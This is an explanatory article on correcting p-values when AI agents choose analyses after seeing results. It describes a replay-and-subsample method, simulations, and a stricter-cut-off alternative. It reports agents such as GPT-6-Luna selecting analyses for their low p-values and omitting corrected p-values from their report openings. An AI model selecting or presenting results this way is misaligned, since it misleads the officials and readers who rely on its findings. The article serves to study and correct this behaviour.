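Gunsilius and colleagues avoid the problem by studying only the analysis the agent reported. They estimate how much more often the agent would choose that analysis when its p-value is low.

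Let q be the reported analysis and u its p-value. Imagine many datasets in which q's null hypothesis is true, and suppose somebody runs q on all of them. The p-values are uniformly distributed, so a share u of them will be u or lower. But the city hears about q only when the agent chooses it. By Bayes' rule, the share of low p-values among those datasets is

Pr(p ≤ u | agent chooses q) = u × Pr(agent chooses q | p ≤ u) / Pr(agent chooses q)

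The fraction on the right is the *selection multiplier*, λ. The corrected p-value, u × λ, is the probability that a report of this analysis would contain a p-value this low by luck. If the agent chooses q regardless of its result, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction.

Gunsilius and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses between two analyses. It chooses the first with probability 1 − p, where p is the first analysis's p-value, and otherwise chooses the second. (An agent that picks the smaller of two independent p-values behaves this way, because the second p-value is larger than p with probability 1 − p.) Across all datasets, the agent chooses the first analysis half the time. When p is at most 0.05, it does so between 95% and 100% of the time, or 97.5% on average. The multiplier is 0.975/0.5, or 1.95, so when the agent reports the first analysis, a nominal 5% test gives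 a false positive 9.75% of the time.

For any value of p, the multiplier in this example is (1 − p/2)/0.5, or 2 − p, which makes the corrected p-value

p × (2 − p) = 2p − p²

A reported 0.03 becomes 0.059, and the reported p-value must be about 0.025 or lower to remain significant.

The same analysis with the same p-value can need very different corrections. In one check, Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna a menu of 108 regressions on immigration and support for welfare, and told it which rule to use to choose one. On the full data, all three rules below led to the same regression, with p = 0.026.

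| Rule the agent followed | Multiplier | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Report one named regression, whatever its result | 1.00 | 0.026 |
| Report the regression with the most negative test statistic | 1.38 | 0.035 |
| Report the named regression if it is significantly negative, otherwise the most negative alternative | 14.31 | 0.366 |

Under the last rule, the agent rarely reports the named regression unless it is significant, so a reader learns almost nothing from its significance. The number of regressions the agent compares is a poor guide to the size of the correction, since under the second rule the agent compares all 108 and the result needs only a small correction.

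### Running the agent again

To estimate the multiplier, the city needs other datasets on which to observe the agent, and it can make them from its own. It also needs two rates. Let a₁ be the chance that the agent chooses q on datasets where q's p-value is at most u, and a₀ the chance on all other datasets. The overall chance of choosing q is then u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀, so

corrected p-value = u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀)

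For the job-training data, the procedure would have five steps.

1. **Run the code.** Draw random subsamples of, say, 200 of the 2,000 participants, and run the agent's saved program on each. A subsample is favourable if it gives a p-value of 0.03 or less.
2. **Replay the agent.** Start the agent afresh on some favourable subsamples and some others, with the original request.
3. **Compare the analyses.** After each replay, ask the agent to state the statistical model and null hypothesis it used. Then show it the description of the original analysis and ask whether the two are the same, ignoring differences in wording.
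4. **Calculate.** Use the share of matches in each group to estimate a₁ and a₀, and put them into the formula.
5. **Allow for chance.** Compute a confidence band for the corrected p-value, which is wider when there are fewer replays. Count the result as significant only if the upper end of the band is below 0.05.

If the agent again chose people under 30 at six months in 20% of the favourable replays and 2% of the others, the multiplier would be about 7.9 and the corrected p-value about 0.24.

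Sorting the subsamples before replaying the agent greatly reduces the number of replays needed. If the scheme has no effect, only about 3% of subsamples will be favourable, so without sorting, the city would have to replay the agent on hundreds of subsamples to learn how it behaves on a few favourable ones. Running the saved program takes very little time by comparison. In some of the experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the program took to run.

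### Why subsamples and not bootstrap samples?

Statisticians often create new datasets with the *bootstrap*, which draws people from the original data with replacement, so the same person can appear several times. A bootstrap sample drawn from 2,000 participants would leave out about 37% of them and repeat many of the others. Repeated rows don't change how an ordinary formula is applied, but an agent that inspects the data may notice them and change its analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues frequently saw agents react to unusual features of the data. In early trials, agents spent time trying to reconcile the subsample's size with the number of participants stated in the codebook, so the researchers began updating the codebook for each replay.

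Smaller bootstrap samples do not solve the problem, because even with 200 draws from 2,000 people, the chance that nobody appears twice is less than 1 in 10,000. A subsample drawn without replacement never repeats anyone, so it looks like a smaller version of the original study.

All the subsamples come from a dataset that led the agent to choose q, so they may share whatever features led to that choice. Gunsilius and colleagues prove that this distortion disappears as the subsamples become a smaller fraction of the data, but their bound is loose at the sizes they used. For subsamples of one tenth of the data, and an analysis the agent chooses one time in ten, the bound allows an error of up to 34 percentage points in the chance of choosing q. The theory therefore offers little assurance for a study of 2,000 people, and the case for the method depends more on its performance in simulations.

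### Does the correction work?

Gunsilius and colleagues applied the correction to GPT-6-Luna's reports on data with no effect and on simulated employment data in which the programme raised employment at twelve months.

| Data | Replays per report | Significant before correction | Significant after correction | Planned test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no effect | 640 | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% (nominal) |
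| Three real studies, no effect | 240 | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% (nominal) |
| Simulated, employment up 6.2 points | 240 | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated, employment up 9.6 points | 240 | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction removed nearly all the false positives. With about 100 datasets in each row, the true rates after correction could plausibly be from about 2% to 12%, so the results do not show that the rate is exactly 5%. With only 240 replays per report, the rate on the simulated data was 2.0%, because wider confidence bands let fewer results pass.

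Another simulation replaced the agent with a simple rule whose exact correction is known. The rule picked the smallest of six p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. With 100 replays in each group, the estimated correction led to the same conclusion as the exact one in 98% of 400 datasets, and the false-positive rate was 4.2%.

The correction reduces power. For the smaller effect, it detected about half of the programmes that worked, compared with 78.8% for a test planned in advance. A holdout of half the participants would have had similar power (51%), provided the search had picked the right outcome. The correction was stricter than necessary with 240 replays, so more replays would probably raise its power.

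The findings that survived correction were reliable. The published percentages imply that 49 of the agent's 99 findings for the smaller effect survived, including none of the 12 about unaffected outcomes. Correction also made a significant result informative again. With 240 replays, such a result was roughly 25 times as likely when the programme worked as when it didn't, although that figure depends on only two false positives.

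Some reports could not be corrected. In 19 of the 99 datasets with no effect, the agent never chose its original analysis again in 640 replays. The procedure then can't estimate a corrected p-value, so it sets the value to 1, which counts as not significant. Among the other 80 datasets, 5 results were false positives, or about 6%.

Even in the other datasets, the agent rarely repeated its analysis. Overall, it chose the original analysis again in 10.1% of favourable replays and 0.31% of the others. At the median multiplier of 19, a reported p-value would have to be below about 0.0026 to remain significant. The estimates were also imprecise because there were so few matches. The 95% bands for the corrected p-values were 0.71 wide on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

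### Minimum wages and immigration

The correction was milder when the agent had a narrower question. Gunsilius and colleagues gave several agents David Card and Alan Krueger's survey of 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. They asked each agent for the most statistically compelling finding among the analyses it could justify. GPT-6-Luna reported that the wage increase raised employment by about three workers per restaurant. The researchers then replayed each agent about 3,000 times on subsamples of 150 restaurants.

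GPT-6-Luna also received survey data from 46 countries and was asked for a brief on immigration and support for welfare. It found less support for government help for the unemployed where there were more immigrants. The table includes this result, which was checked with 1,000 replays.

| Question and agent | Reported p-value | Chosen again, favourable subsamples | Chosen again, other subsamples | Multiplier | Corrected p-value |
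|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage, GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.043 |
| Minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.053 |
| Minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 |
| Immigration, GPT-6-Luna | 0.012 | 15.8% | 6.4% | 2.42 | 0.030 |

GPT-6-Luna's minimum-wage result narrowly fails the test because the upper end of its confidence band is 0.052. Its immigration result passes, even though the agent had compared six outcomes and kept the one with "the clearest negative estimate".

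Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of selection on the minimum-wage question. It refused to lead with the most compelling finding in 97.1% of replays. The model probably wasn't just remembering how Card and Krueger analysed the data. It named them in 18.7% of replays, but disguising the data hardly changed the multiplier (1.01). However, the same model often reported false effects in the employment data, so a multiplier measured on one question is little help in predicting how the agent will behave on another.

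The minimum-wage replays also show which choices depended on the results. The agents could measure employment in four main ways and include or leave out differences between restaurant chains. They chose each of these options at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result, and one of them 12.6 times as often.

Nobody knows the true effect in either application, so they illustrate the correction but cannot confirm that it gave the right answer.

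### Why the agents' own corrections fail

Agents often correct for multiple tests without being told to. GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications in its minimum-wage analysis and applied Holm's method, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The replay correction gave a p-value of 0.053.

Holm's method controls false positives only if the list of tests is fixed in advance and includes everything the agent might report. GPT-6.1-Sol's list depended on the data. On different subsamples it counted between 6 and 194 tests, and in 25% to 36% of replays it chose an analysis outside the original 26. Across the replays, agents reported 129 distinct analyses, and correcting for even 38 would have raised the p-value to 1. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that the agent's list was too short for a valid correction, even though correcting for it already made the result non-significant.

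Even a correct list of the tests would not give the right correction for each analysis. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests limits the false positive rate only on average across the analyses an agent might report. It is therefore too strict for an analysis the agent would report whatever the result, and can be too lenient for one it reports rarely and almost only when the result is significant.

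The agents also applied their corrections inconsistently. In the simulated employment data with no effect, GPT-6-Luna corrected 58% of its significant main findings, while the other three models corrected nearly all of theirs. But the agents gave the corrected p-value in the opening of their reports for only 7% to 25% of these findings, depending on the model. None of the agents used the corrected p-value as the official result of its analysis.

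This inconsistency can also hide real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues examined 49 datasets with a real effect on employment in which GPT-6.1-Sol had reported the same analysis. The agent corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. After the agent's own corrections, 30 of the 49 findings remained significant, compared with 39 under a correction based on how often the agent chose that analysis. The researchers calculated this second correction from fresh datasets with no effect, which a real study would not have. The nine findings that were significant only under the second correction all had reported p-values between 0.003 and 0.02. Three other findings had p-values in the same range but remained significant only because the agent had not corrected them.

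### What could make the replay correction wrong?

The most demanding assumption is that the agent selects results the same way at every sample size. The multiplier comes from subsamples of 200 people, but the city needs the one for 2,000. Suppose the scheme really reduced debt. With 2,000 participants, the agent would usually see that effect and report it, choosing employment among people under 30 only when its p-value was even smaller. With 200 participants, the effect on debt would be hard to distinguish from noise, so the agent would choose the employment result more readily and the replays would give too small a multiplier. Running more replays would not correct this error, because it comes from the size of the subsamples.

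The simulations with a real effect test this only to a limited extent. In 13 of those datasets, the agent reported an outcome that the programme did not affect, and the correction rejected all 13 findings. The simulations with no effect do not test it, because they contain no real effect that could disappear in a smaller sample.

The method also relies on the agent to describe its program accurately and to judge correctly whether two analyses match. For the minimum-wage data, Gunsilius and colleagues had a stronger model judge GPT-6-Luna's matches. If the original test was unsuitable, the corrected p-value will be wrong too. The comparison ignores how the agent calculates standard errors, so an agent could try several calculations and keep the one with the lowest p-value without increasing the multiplier.

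The subsamples must consist of independent units. For the lottery, the units were people, but in the immigration data they were whole countries, because people in one country share the same level of immigration. With only 46 countries, the researchers had to use subsamples of 16 countries, or 35% of the data, although the theory requires each subsample to be a small fraction of the data. The method does not cover data in which every observation depends on its neighbours, such as a single economy's growth over time.

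The prompt must not depend on the results. If a city official found the first report dull and asked for another try, the official's judgment would be part of the selection, and nobody can replay that judgment. The city also needs access to the same model with the same settings, which may be impossible once the company has withdrawn the model.

Even when all these assumptions hold, the method corrects only the p-value. The estimate of 8 percentage points is probably still too large. Gunsilius and colleagues say that a corrected confidence interval is possible in principle but would take more computation.

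They do not give the cost in dollars. If each replay cost $1.68, as each analysis in the persona experiment did, 640 replays would cost about $1,075, and the 3,000 replays for the minimum-wage study would cost about $5,000. That is expensive for a routine check, though much less than a second lottery would cost.

### A stricter cut-off for everyone

A simpler approach is to assume that everyone searches and use a stricter threshold. McCloskey and Michaillat (2026), in *Critical Values Robust to P-Hacking*, recommend dividing the significance level by five, so a result needs a p-value of about 0.01 to count as significant at the 5% level. Readers can apply this to any published p-value, including those from human researchers, without any replays.

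The number five comes from a model of researchers' incentives in an earlier version of the paper, *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* (2020). In the model, significant results bring larger rewards, so a researcher keeps collecting new samples and testing them until one is significant or time runs out. A stricter cut-off leads researchers to run more tests, so a correction based on how many they run today would be too weak. McCloskey and Michaillat therefore look for a cut-off that gives the intended error rate after researchers have adjusted to it.

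Suppose a researcher keeps testing until a result is significant, and after each test has an 81% chance of finishing another before the deadline. If there is no real effect and the cut-off is 0.05, the researcher will run 4.3 tests on average and report a false positive about 22% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.01, the average rises to about five tests, but each has only a 1% chance of a false positive, so the overall rate is about the intended 5%. McCloskey and Michaillat estimate the chance of finishing another test from records of how studies progress in the social and medical sciences. Their cut-off also keeps the error rate at or below 5% when the tests are positively correlated, as they often are when a researcher tries several specifications on the same data.

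Those records describe people, who run out of time, money or patience. If an agent had a 99% chance of finishing each further test, the same calculation would give a required cut-off of about 0.0005. With the equivalent of 76 independent tests, as in GPT-6-Luna's search of the employment data, a cut-off of 0.01 would still produce at least one false positive 53% of the time.

A single cut-off can also be too strict, because it is the same for every analyst. Claude Sonnet 5.5's minimum-wage result (p = 0.041) would fail at 0.01, although the replays showed no sign that the agent had selected it for its p-value. GPT-6-Luna's immigration result (p = 0.012) would also narrowly fail, but it remains significant after the replay correction. For a reader who has only a published p-value and cannot make these distinctions, 0.01 is still much safer than 0.05.
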